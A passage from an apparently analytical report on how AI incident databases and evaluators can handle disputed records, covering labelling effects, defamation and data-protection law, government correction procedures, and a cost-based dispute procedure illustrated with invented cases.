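Labelling only a few false headlines could therefore do more harm than good. If a site labelled 10 of 100 false headlines and these rates applied, the average participant would consider sharing about 34, up from about 30 with no labels. Labels would reduce the total only if they covered about a third or more of the false headlines. This calculation assumes that the number of labels doesn't change their effect on unlabelled headlines, which may well be wrong.

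Clayton and colleagues looked for the same effect, but their tags made no clear difference to belief in unlabelled headlines, true or false. They might have missed the effect, because it was slight in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues and their own study was smaller. It might also be absent in some settings. AI record keepers should treat the effect as possible but not established.

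Avoiding labels altogether wouldn't solve the problem, because without flags all of the scientific literature "looks clean", as a researcher points out in The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* (2026). A better remedy is to mark verified headlines, which removed the effect and even slightly reversed it (last row of the table). Participants could no longer assume that a headline without a warning had passed a check, because those that had passed had their own mark.

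An incident database could do something similar by giving every entry a review status, such as "no later check" or "checked against the court's ruling, 3 May 2026". It shouldn't mark an entry "verified" if an editor only compared it with the newspaper article. Most entries would keep the status "no later check" for years, which might be embarrassing, but readers would stop mistaking an absence of complaints for confirmation.

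In these labelling experiments, members of the public looked at news headlines for a few seconds. Someone choosing an AI tool for a hospital has more time and more at stake, and might read the notice behind a label or might rule out any supplier with an incident. The staff of an AI database could test this by showing buyers the same set of entries with no labels, with a few disputed labels, or with a review status on every entry, and asking which products they would still consider. They would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one from 29.8% to 36.2%, if each person judged one unlabelled entry. The set should include true entries as well as false ones, because a label that makes buyers doubt everything would look successful if the researchers tested only false entries.

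## Defamation, data protection and other legal routes to changing a record

Corrections and labels reach readers only if the record keeper agrees to publish them. If it refuses, a company can sue for defamation, which is slow and expensive. A person in Europe can also use data-protection rights, which are free to invoke. Someone who objects to a US government evaluation can ask the agency for a correction, but probably can't get a court to order one.

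Few disputes reach a judge. Usually a lawyer sends a letter, and the record keeper guesses how a court would rule and how much litigation would cost, then decides whether to comply.

### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. In the US, the plaintiff generally has to show that a statement on a matter of public concern was false, whereas in England the *Defamation Act 2013* requires the publisher to show that it was substantially true. A London editor who relied on one newspaper article may therefore be unable to prove a statement that is true.

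English law screens out minor complaints by requiring that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. A start-up that lost its main customer over an incident entry might meet that test, but irritation at an entry would not be enough for a large developer to do so.

American law protects publishers mainly by requiring defamation plaintiffs to prove fault. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that a federal judge had thrown out a $3.8 billion suit by Donald Trump's social media company against the Washington Post, because the company had no evidence from which a jury could find actual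 malice. A leading AI developer would probably have to prove actual malice too, but a nurse named in an incident entry probably wouldn't.

Courts judge fault mainly as of the time of publication, so later proof that a claim was false doesn't turn an honest mistake into malice. But an editor who receives that proof and then repeats the claim in a new entry is much more exposed to liability. Sending evidence early therefore helps the subject, even if the editor seems unlikely to act on it.

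Opinions get more protection than facts if readers can see what they are based on. The ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) describes the American rule as protecting opinions when speakers share the facts behind them. The English Act requires a publisher to indicate the basis of an opinion "in general or specific terms".

Evaluators have a legal reason to resist some redactions. An evaluator that calls a company's monitoring "poor" and reports that it covers 12% of sessions has stated an opinion and its basis. If the company strikes out the 12%, "poor" may look like a claim about undisclosed facts. Replacing the figure with "less than a quarter" would probably give enough of the basis in England, and would help in the US.

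### What "allegedly" does

In a hypothetical example, an incident database publishes an entry titled "Larkfield Hiring Tool Allegedly Rejected Every Applicant Over 50". How much the word "allegedly" protects the database against a defamation claim depends on the rest of the record.

| Situation | Does "allegedly" protect the editor? |
|---|---|
| A rejected applicant made the claim in a lawsuit, and the entry summarises the lawsuit accurately | Yes, though naming the lawsuit in the title would help more |
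| The claim comes from an anonymous social media post | Somewhat in the US, where it helps to show that the editor didn't pretend to know; much less in England |
| The lawsuit is about another firm's tool, and the editor confused the two | No, because nobody alleged this about Larkfield |
| The editor had already seen logs disproving the claim | No, because the editor knew it was false |
| The description below the title says flatly that the tool "discriminated against older workers" | Hardly, because a court reads the title and the text together |

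England is stricter in the second row because merely repeating what others have said is no defence there, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Otherwise anyone could spread a false accusation by putting "allegedly" in front of it. The AI Incident Database's rules on wording are good editorial practice, but they don't give an editor legal immunity.

The first row is safer because both countries protect fair and accurate reports of many official documents. An English publisher can summarise a document that a court has released, or a notice that a government has issued to the public, without proving that its contents are true. The publisher loses this protection if it acts with malice or, under an older statute, if it refuses to publish the subject's reasonable reply. Most US states protect similar reports, though some exclude reports of a legal complaint that no judge has acted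 on yet. An accurate report of a police statement can be protected even when the police were wrong, as they were about the empty driver's seat in the Spring crash.

English law also gives editors a reason to include both sides. A publisher can defend a statement on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. If the statement is part of an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court must disregard the publisher's failure to verify the accusation. Reporting the applicant's claim and Larkfield's denial with equal care is therefore safer for the editor, as well as fairer to Larkfield.

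In England, evaluators can also gain protection from defamation claims by publishing in an academic journal. The defence covers a statement on a scientific matter, unless it is malicious, if the editor and at least one expert independently reviewed it before publication. Fair summaries of the paper are protected too. An evaluator that posts the same findings on its own website doesn't get this defence, even if colleagues checked them.

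A claimant in England normally has one year from first publication to sue for defamation, and reposting substantially the same statement in much the same way doesn't restart that period. A lawyer who discovers an entry two years later would need the court's permission to sue. If a claimant wins, an English court can order the website's operator to remove the statement and the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. American courts are much more reluctant to order speech taken down, so a plaintiff there might win damages while the entry stays online.

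### Suing the critic

A company or person with a weak case can still sue to make a critic pay for lawyers. Campaigners call such a suit a SLAPP, for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". California's law against these suits lets a defendant ask for early dismissal, normally pauses the exchange of evidence, and makes the plaintiff show that the claim has some prospect of success. A defendant who wins usually recovers legal fees. Many other states have similar laws of varying strength. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to provide early dismissal and other safeguards in cross-border cases.

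Francesca Gino's suit shows that defendants can win a defamation case and still have to pay their own legal fees. Gino sued Harvard and the three Data Colada bloggers for defamation in August 2023, after the allegations of faked data. The bloggers wrote in *Our (First?) Day In Court* (2024) that "nothing much" happened for the next nine months. *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada* (2024), an article in Poets & Quants, reports that Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, along with a claim that Harvard and the bloggers had conspired.

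Part of the ruling concerned notices Harvard sent to journals requesting retractions. Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024) quotes Joun's reasoning that the notices "do not directly accuse Professor Gino of data fraud" and disclose Harvard's basis at length. A record keeper that retracts an evaluation could write its notice the same way, describing what is wrong with the data without speculating about who was responsible.

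According to UCLA Faculty Association's *The (Seemingly) Endless Story* (2025), the bloggers asked the court in May 2025 to make Gino and Gino's former lawyers pay their legal expenses, calling the suit frivolous and punitive. Judge Joun refused in July. Joun had found the defamation claims "weak" but, according to Poets & Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025), thought the bloggers hadn't shown bad faith. That seems a reasonable reading of a strict rule, but it left the three academics to pay their own legal expenses for a suit they had won. By then, Harvard had fired Gino. The Harvard Crimson reported that Gino's breach-of-contract claim against the university could go ahead, so the 2024 ruling didn't end the case.

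In July 2023, the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had criticised it for leaving hateful posts and disinformation online. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, X claimed that the centre had broken X's terms of service by scraping, or collecting data automatically. X could therefore seek damages for lost advertising without proving that anything in the centre's research was false.

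The judge dismissed X's suit against the non-profit CCDH on 25 March 2024, finding that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed, and it is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

This case is more relevant to AI evaluators than Gino's, because nearly all of them test models through accounts whose terms they had to accept. A developer that dislikes a finding could claim that the test broke its rules on automated use or bypassing safeguards. The dismissal is encouraging, but one trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Written permission to test, as in the safe harbours that some researchers have proposed, would protect evaluators better.

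A critic can also be sued abroad. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that a US appeals court lifted an order blocking X's Irish defamation suit against the watchdog Media Matters. The court did so because Media Matters had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California. US courts can refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American free-speech standards, but Media Matters still has to pay for a defence in Dublin or risk losing by default.

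American websites have a separate defence, Section 230, against most claims over what their users post. It would probably cover a report that a user submits to an incident database, but not a description written by the database's own editors. In August 2026, in a case against Meta, a federal appeals panel held that a website can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies this defence. The EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) argues that websites will now face longer and costlier suits. The EFF campaigns for online speech and may be inclined to stress the danger, but a longer suit is harder on a small database than on Meta.

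### Section 5 notices in England and Wales

Section 5 of the Defamation Act gives websites a way to avoid liability for a user's post without judging whether it is true. For example, an anonymous user might write on a British incident forum that a tutoring firm's chatbot sent sexual messages to a pupil, and the firm might deny it. The UK's *Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013* set the timetable.

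| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October | The firm sends a notice that identifies the post, explains what it means and what is inaccurate or unsupported, and confirms that the firm can't identify the user well enough to sue |
| By Thursday 8 October | The forum forwards the notice to the user and acknowledges it to the firm, within 48 hours |
| By midnight on Tuesday 13 October | The user must reply, on or before the fifth day after the forum sent the notice |
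| By Thursday 15 October | If the user hasn't replied, the forum removes the post and tells the firm |

Weekends and bank holidays count toward the user's five days but not toward the forum's 48-hour periods. To keep the post up, the user must give the forum a full name and postal address. The forum then tells the firm that the post is staying and passes on the user's details only if the user agrees or a court orders it. The firm's next step is to go to court.

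If the forum has no private way to contact the user, it must remove the post within the first 48 hours. It must also do so, without asking, if the user has reposted the same accusation after two earlier removals.

Forums do not have to follow this procedure. The UK Government's *Guidance on Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and Regulations* (2014) explains that a forum may leave a post up because it believes the user, but must then rely on another defence. If the firm already knows who the user is, the forum keeps its section 5 defence without following the timetable. The procedure is also hard to follow, and the barristers' chambers 5RB complained about the "mental gymnastics" it demands (reported in Inner Temple Library, 2014).

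Editors who write their own incident entries can't use section 5, because it covers only what other people post. They could still copy the contents of the notice, because requiring objectors to identify the exact words and say what is wrong with them saves everyone time. They shouldn't copy the rule that a post is removed if its author doesn't respond. A pupil's parent who told the truth may be too frightened to hand over a home address, and the firm would then get the post removed in nine days without producing any evidence.

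### Data protection

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects "natural persons", so a company can't use it, though a firm that bears its owner's name may be a partial exception. If an incident entry wrongly links a nurse to a dosing error, the nurse could ask for three things.

| Right | What the nurse could ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification | Correct the claim, or add a statement if it is incomplete | The data must be inaccurate or incomplete |
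| Erasure | Delete the name | Doesn't apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information, or for some research |
| Restriction | Stop displaying the name while the record keeper checks the claim | Some uses may continue, for example to protect another person's rights |

The record keeper normally has a month to respond and can take two more for a complex request. If it refuses, the nurse can complain to a regulator for free. A record keeper that corrects or erases personal data must also tell those it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Telling them may well be impossible if anyone can download the dataset anonymously.

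Restriction is the most useful of these rights during a dispute, because the nurse doesn't have to win first.

But EU countries must make exemptions for journalism and academic expression where these are needed to protect free speech, and the details vary by country. The EU's Court of Justice has read "journalism" broadly enough to include people outside the press, so there is a reasonable argument that an incident database qualifies. Countries may also limit the rights to rectification and restriction where these would seriously impair research. The case for applying that exception to the nurse looks weak, because a study of dosing errors doesn't need anyone's name. It is also uncertain whether the GDPR applies to the AI Incident Database at all, since it generally covers an organisation based outside the EU only if that organisation offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour.

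### Who must prove that a claim is false

The Court of Justice addressed disputed facts in *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20), decided on 8 December 2022. Two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to stop showing some critical articles in searches for their names, saying the articles were inaccurate. Google answered that it didn't know whether the articles were accurate.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a person who asks a search engine to remove a link must show that the linked information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to sue the publisher first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine must remove the link.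 Otherwise it may refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court. Once the search engine learns of such proceedings, it must warn users about them.

Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022), a commentary on a barristers' blog, describes this as an attempt to avoid burdening either side unreasonably. The ruling would work well for the nurse, because a hospital rota showing a holiday that week should be enough, though a bare denial wouldn't be. The required warning is in effect a disputed label, triggered by a formal complaint to an outside body rather than by the subject's word alone.

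The ruling covers search engines, and a publisher's duties may differ. Removing a search result leaves the article online for anyone looking for the event. An incident database could offer the same compromise by asking search engines not to index pages that name private individuals. Researchers could still use the entry, but a prospective employer who searched for the nurse's name would be much less likely to see it.

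### Government evaluations

The US government also publishes adverse findings about named AI developers, for example through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) describes the Chinese company's models as behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts a later model about eight months behind the frontier. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

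The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to let affected people ask for corrections. NIST's procedure defines an affected person as anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information, so DeepSeek would seem to qualify. The requester must prove that a correction is necessary. NIST aims to answer or give a status report within 60 days, and can't take more than 120 without the requester's consent. It must respond to each argument about the data. The requester then has 30 days to appeal to an official who had no part in the first decision.

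These are better terms than any private AI tracker offers, but the procedure excludes press releases and "fundamental research communications". The second exclusion mattered in a dispute over a benchmark figure. In May 2025, the cryptographer Bernstein (2025) asked NIST to correct the amount of computation it had listed for an encryption method called Classic McEliece. Bernstein, who belonged to the team behind the method, argued that NIST had used a figure for old software and overstated the amount about fourfold.

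NIST (2025) refused 89 days later. It classed the whole series of reports as fundamental research communication, which the procedure does not cover. It added that it would have kept the figure anyway, because it had copied the figure accurately from a public source. It also disagreed that the figure described the old software. Bernstein had complained that the source already carried a warning about outdated numbers in April 2024, almost a year before the report came out. NIST replied that it had collected the data before the warning appeared.

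Checking that a number matches its source is the same weak test that debt collectors have applied to credit disputes. NIST answered the stronger objection, about software versions, only by saying it was confident. Running the newer software, as Bernstein suggested, would have been more persuasive. In the appeal, Bernstein accused the office of stonewalling and asked for a corrected table and two apologies. NIST had an entirely new group review the case, and it upheld the refusal.

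Bernstein probably couldn't have gone further. In *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023), a group that believes explosives brought down a World Trade Center building sued NIST for refusing to correct its report on the collapse. A trial court dismissed the case because the group had suffered no injury that would entitle it to sue. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal, repeating an earlier holding that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties". The group's theory was far-fetched, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to a developer with a good objection.

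There is no known request to correct one of the centre's AI evaluations. NIST posts the requests it receives, and its page has a heading only for 2025, the year of Bernstein's, though a recent request might not have appeared there yet. The Act seems to get little use at some other agencies too, as the National Archives' *Information Quality Correction Requests* lists no requests for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. If DeepSeek filed a request, NIST could call the evaluation fundamental research, as it did with Bernstein's report. That would be harder to justify for an evaluation that the government publishes to warn businesses about a product.

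The Act also does not cover findings that an agency has not released. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) complained that the centre was no longer publishing some of its results on Chinese models. A member of Congress might get an answer to such a complaint, but the correction procedure covers only information that NIST has released.

### Small record keepers and people wrongly named

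Suppose a company's lawyer threatens to sue a volunteer-run database over a true entry. The volunteers think there is a 5% chance of a suit, which would cost $80,000 to get dismissed. Keeping the entry therefore has an expected cost of $4,000, while deleting it costs almost nothing. A sensible, honest editor might delete it, even though readers would lose a true warning.

That is a good argument for strong laws against SLAPPs, especially ones that make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. But under such a law, a nurse with an honest claim and incomplete evidence could lose an early motion and owe the database's fees. Even without that risk, few nurses could afford a defamation suit. Making defamation suits easier to win would mostly help companies, which already have lawyers, and would further frighten people who run small databases.

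Rights like those in the GDPR fit the problem better because individuals can afford to use them and companies can't use them to protect their own reputations. Record keepers outside Europe could offer these rights voluntarily. A small company wrongly named in an entry would still have no cheap legal remedy and would have to rely on the record keeper's own procedure.

Database editors can also discourage legal threats by publishing them. If they remove an entry under legal pressure, they could post a notice saying so and attach the company's letter where the law allows. This would do little harm to a company with a sound complaint, but it might deter one that only wanted to suppress the subject, especially if its lawyers knew how much attention Company Doe's lawsuit drew to the report it was meant to keep from the public.

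## Deciding a dispute: the costs of error and a worked procedure

An editor usually has to respond to a complaint before anyone knows who is right. Volunteers who compare an $80,000 lawsuit with the trouble of deleting an entry are weighing the expected harm to themselves. They can also weigh the expected harm to the subject if a false claim stays up against the expected harm to readers if a true one is removed.

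### When to leave, label or remove

Let p be the probability that the disputed claim is false. The costs below are invented for an entry about a company, and only their ratios matter.

| Response | Cost if the claim is false | Cost if it is true | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Label as disputed | 4 | 3 | 4p + 3(1 − p) |
| Remove | 0 | 40 | 40(1 − p) |

Removing a true entry does the most harm here because readers lose a warning. A label reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm of a false claim, and it makes some readers doubt a true one.

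The cost of labelling simplifies to 3 + p. This equals the cost of leaving the entry alone when 10p = 3 + p, so p = 1/3, and the cost of removing it when 3 + p = 40 − 40p, so p = 37/41, or about 0.90. The editor should therefore leave the entry alone when p is below one-third, label it when p is between one-third and 0.90, and remove it when p is higher. If the editor knows what the entry should have said, correcting it is better than removing it, but 0.90 is still a reasonable threshold for changing the text.

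Without the option to label, the editor would have to switch from leaving to removing at p = 0.8, where each has an expected loss of 8. Labelling has an expected loss of 3.8 at that point.

To use other numbers, let L be the cost of leaving a false claim, R the cost of removing a true one, a the cost of labelling a false one, and b the cost of labelling a true one. If p is the probability that the claim is false, labelling beats leaving when p is above b/(L − a + b), and removal beats labelling when p is above (R − b)/(R − b + a).

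The thresholds are much lower for a private individual. Suppose the harm from falsely linking a nurse to a dosing error is 60 instead of 10, and that labeling the claim "disputed" only halves it, because an employer who sees the label may still hire someone else. If the editor can remove the name and keep the rest of the entry, the harm from removing a true claim is perhaps 5 instead of 40.

| What the editor might remove | Leave if p is below | Label if p is between | Remove if p is above |
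|---|---|---|---|
| Whole entry about a company | 33% | 33% and 90% | 90% |
| Whole entry about a nurse | 9% | 9% and 55% | 55% |
| Only the nurse's name | 8% | Never | 8% |
| A score in a developer's system card | 33% | 33% and 56% | 56% |

So the editor should remove the nurse's name on fairly slight evidence, and labeling it is never the best choice. The last row is based on an assumed harm of 8 for deleting a true score, since customers lose some information but not a warning.

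### What the bare fact of a dispute is worth

Many editors would raise p when a complaint arrives, but how far they should raise it depends on how often subjects dispute correct entries. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong and that subjects dispute 90 of those 100.

| Share of right entries that subjects dispute | Right entries disputed | All disputes | p for a disputed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
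| 60% | 540 | 630 | 90/630, about 14% |
| 5% | 45 | 135 | 90/135, about 67% |

In the first row, the complaint raises p only from 10% to 14%, so the editor should leave the entry unchanged. In the second row, the same complaint justifies a label.

Companies may well be in the first row, because the fear of liability that McGregor describes gives them a reason to contest even accurate entries.

AI is also making complaints easier to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources attributed a surge in requests to AI. In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was easily produced, legally sophisticated text from language models. The collection can't show how much of each surge AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT came out. But if a company can produce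 a persuasive objection to every entry in an afternoon, an objection is weak evidence that an entry is wrong.

The editor's own rule can have the same effect. Once companies learn that any complaint leads to a label, more of them will complain about true entries, and p will fall below the level that justified the label.

### Evidence, signatures and penalties

Evidence helps an editor more than a complaint does because it is harder to produce when the entry is right. Suppose a company sends a dated contract that it would be 20 times as likely to have if the claim were false as if it were true. Before the contract arrived, the odds that the claim was false were 1 to 6, the 14% above. Multiplying them by 20 gives 20 to 6, so p rises to about 77%.

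A filing fee would also reduce the number of complaints, but it would mostly filter complainants by wealth. If a label could save a company a $20,000 contract, a baseless complaint with a 5% chance of success is worth $1,000 to it, so a $100 fee wouldn't deter the company but might well deter a nurse between jobs. Schmitz and colleagues make the same objection to fees for public services. They prefer structured forms and identity checks, though these take longer to build.

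They also note that limiting the number of requests doesn't help with long ones. Some letters to German social courts in their collection ran to more than 4,000 pages. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). An AI database could allow two pages per dispute, with documents attached, and one open dispute per person on each entry.

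Requiring a signed statement that the complaint is true is a fairer filter than charging a fee, because an honest person can sign at no expense. It works only if signing a false statement has consequences. If the database finds that a company signed something it knew to be untrue, it could publish that finding and refuse to open the company's disputes without documents for the next year. It shouldn't penalise people merely for losing a dispute, because a nurse who is right may still be unable to prove it.

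Even requiring documents can shut out poorer people. A nurse may have only a memory of being on holiday that week, because the hospital holds the rota. For private individuals, the editor should accept a signed statement alone as grounds for removing a name, and should let a union or a friend fill in the form.

### A procedure in ten steps

The procedure below is for an incident database, but an evaluator could use most of it.

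| Step | Rule | Practice it borrows | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Anyone may dispute a claim, but must tell the editor who they are and what stake they have | The CVE programme, where anyone can dispute a record | Only the subject may object, as with credit files |
| Evidence | The exact words, the change wanted, and a document or signed statement | The CPSC's rules on inaccurate reports | A filing fee |
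| Acknowledgement | Within three business days; the editor also tells the source and, where safe, the harmed person | The CVE programme's time limit, and FINRA's notice to state regulators | An automatic receipt |
| Interim label | Within five business days, if p seems to be above one-third; a private person's name comes off during the check | The dispute notices in the US data bank on doctors, and the EU right to restriction | A label on every disputed entry |
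| Deadline | 30 days, plus 15 if important new evidence arrives | US credit reporting law | No fixed limit, as in COPE's advice to journals |
| Decision-maker | Someone who didn't work on the entry and has no financial tie to either side | NIST's appeals, which go to an official with no part in the first decision | An outside expert panel |
| Reasons | An answer to each argument, and a note of what the editor checked | NIST's correction procedure | A standard code, as in credit disputes |
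| Appeal | One, within 30 days of the decision, to someone outside the database, who has 30 days to rule | NIST's 30-day limit for filing an appeal | Several levels, as in the CVE programme |
| Public log | The claim, the dates and the outcome of every dispute | The CPSC's yearly figures for Congress | Totals only |
| Notice to data users | A status field and a downloadable list of changes | NISO's advice to publishers | Emails to known users |

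The interim label is the step most open to abuse. An editor can't calculate p in five days, but can decide whether they would still bet two to one that the entry is right. If they would, the entry stays unlabelled, though the subject can have a short reply published next to it immediately. If they wouldn't, the editor should add a label identifying the objector and the evidence that would settle the dispute.

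Thirty days has a precedent in AI auditing. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes an audit of pymetrics, a hiring software company, in which the auditors gave the company 30 days to address negative findings before publication. That period was for fixing a product, and an editor who only has to rule on a sentence can often do so sooner.

If the deadline passes without an answer, the entry keeps its current label and gets a date for the next review. The exception is a private person's name, which should stay off the entry. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid result of an evaluation, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. It should be a valid result of a dispute for the same reason.

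Finding someone without a stake can be hard. The AI Incident Database is looking for sponsors among firms that sell AI safety and compliance services, and McGregor (2026) offers them "direct input into the development of the database" in *Funding the AIID*. This may never affect an entry, but if a sponsor or a sponsor's client disputes one, someone whose work the sponsor doesn't pay for should decide the dispute. Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude anyone who holds shares in the company or whose immediate family does.

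During an appeal, the first decision should stand. Otherwise, a company could delay an unwelcome correction by appealing against it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes the same rule for audits inside AI research organisations, where an audit's restrictions stay in force until the people affected fix the problem or win their appeal. The review board it proposes can also order a new audit by a separate team, which a volunteer database could rarely afford.

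Emails wouldn't reach most data users. McGregor reports that in November 2025 the AI Incident Database transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 complete downloads, and suspects that AI agents may account for some of the traffic. Software can check a list of changes even if the database's maintainers don't know who runs the software.

### A start-up blamed for another firm's tool

In the first invented dispute, an incident entry names Tarn Health as the developer of a triage tool that sent home a man with chest pains. Tarn had sold the tool to a company called Osprey before the hospital's version existed.

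| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | Tarn quotes the words "developed by Tarn Health", asks for Osprey's name instead, and attaches the sale contract with a signed statement |
| Wednesday 13 January | The editor acknowledges the dispute and writes to the journalist, the hospital, the patient's lawyer and Osprey |
| Friday 15 January | With p at about 77%, the editor adds "Tarn Health disputes that it built this version; we have asked the hospital" |
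| Tuesday 26 January | The hospital confirms that Osprey supplied the tool |
| Thursday 28 January | A second editor changes the name, publishes the old and new wording with reasons, and adds the correction to the log and the list of changes |

If the hospital's answer is ten times as likely if Tarn is right as if Tarn is wrong, p rises from 77% to about 97%, well above the threshold for changing the text. The account of what happened to the patient does not change.

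The editor wrote to Osprey early because correcting one company's entry meant accusing another. If Osprey had objected and the hospital hadn't replied, the editor could have named neither company. Atherton and McGregor allow a general class in the developer field when a source establishes a developer's role but not its name, so "clinical software developers" would have been accurate in the meantime.

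### A test with the safety filter off

The second dispute is about an evaluator's report. Calder Lab reports that a model from Novane wrote convincing scam emails in 62 of 200 attempts, or 31%. On Monday 1 March 2027, Novane asks for a retraction because Calder had switched off the safety filter that protects customers. Calder acknowledges the request on Wednesday.

Novane has made two complaints, and p differs between them. Calder's logs support the count of 62, so the probability that the count is wrong might be 3%, and Calder keeps the number. But the report's summary refers only to "Novane's model", and the missing filter is mentioned on page 14, so the chance that the summary misleads readers about the product looks more like 60%. On Monday 8 March, Calder labels that sentence of the summary as disputed and leaves the rest of the report unmarked.

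Calder asks an engineer from another evaluator to decide. The engineer owns no Novane shares and had no part in the test. On Thursday 25 March, Novane gives Calder access to the filtered version, and the engineer extends the deadline from 31 March to 15 April. With the filter on, the model writes the emails in 6 of 200 attempts (3%, 95% confidence interval about 1% to 6%).

On Friday 9 April, the engineer rejects the retraction and orders a correction. The summary now gives both figures and the setting for each. Novane appeals on 20 April, arguing that the 31% should be removed because no customer can turn the filter off. The corrected summary stays up during the appeal. On 20 May, a different outsider rules that the figure is accurate and useful to anyone worried about people getting past the filter, and Calder publishes Novane's disagreement underneath.

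If Calder had chosen the setting in advance and recorded it in a dated plan, it could more easily have answered the suspicion that it tried both settings and reported the worse one. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plans before testing and to explain later changes. If Novane had refused access to the filtered version, Calder could still have corrected the summary by adding "with the safety filter off" and noting the refusal.

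### A clinic's challenge to a system card

The third dispute is harder to run because the developer controls the record. The system card reports 91% on a medical test, but the model got 78 out of 100 when the clinic ran the test. The clinic files its challenge with an outside registry on Monday 3 May 2027. It quotes the disputed sentence, saves a copy of the card, and attaches its settings and all 100 answers.

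The developer acknowledges the challenge on Thursday 6 May. On Monday 10 May, the registry marks the score as disputed on its own page. On 18 May, the developer points out that the clinic had capped the model's reasoning to save money. The clinic removes the cap and gets 89 out of 100, with a confidence interval of roughly 81% to 94%, which is consistent with the card.

On Wednesday 2 June, day 30, a registry reviewer with no tie to the developer or its competitors finds that the 91% score can stand but that the card should have described the reasoning setting. The developer adds a dated note to the card that scores fall when customers limit reasoning. Logging only "dispute rejected" would be inaccurate, because the clinic was right that the card had misled it, even though it was wrong about the score.

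If the developer had ignored the challenge, the registry would have reported on 2 June that it had received no answer, with the clinic's results next to the card's figure.

### How many hours it would take

The first of these disputes is the most common kind of work for an incident database. An ordinary case might take 4.5 hours: half an hour to acknowledge and sort, half an hour for letters, two hours to check the evidence, an hour to write the reasons, and half an hour to update the entry and the log. If one dispute in five is appealed and each appeal adds four hours, the average is 5.3 hours, close to the CPSC's figure of five to six hours.

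The number of new entries gives a rough base for estimating the number of disputes. The AI Incident Database added 466 entries in a year, from Incident 1153, the first in the *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), to Incident 1618, the last in the roundup for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The count rose from 108 in the winter roundup to 148 in the summer one, partly because Atherton searched for older incidents in Kosovo.

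| Assumption | Disputes a year | Hours a year | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of new entries, as at SaferProducts.gov | 9 | 48 | 1 |
| 90% of wrong entries and 5% of right ones | 63 | 334 | 6 |
| 90% of wrong entries and 60% of right ones | 294 | 1,558 | 30 |

The last two rows again assume that 10% of entries are wrong. Disputes over the older entries would be additional, and would probably arrive in a rush when the form first appeared.

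Four volunteers who each gave two hours a week could provide about 400 hours a year, enough for the middle row but not the last. Under the evidence rule, if 250 of the 294 complaints came without evidence and each of those took half an hour to answer, the total would fall to about 358 hours.

If that is still too much, the database should first stop ruling on companies' complaints about severity and tone, and publish their replies instead. These rulings take a long time and resolve little. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a third of the 63 disputes were about severity or tone, this change would save about 100 hours.

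The database should cut appeals by companies next, which would save roughly another 34 hours. It should keep appeals by individuals, the three-day acknowledgement and the list of changes, because they take little time and the people who depend on them have few other options.

Language models could do some of the sorting, such as checking that a complaint quotes the entry and includes a document. In MIT's pilot, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classification schemes. But the team had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the result may overstate how well the model would do on others.

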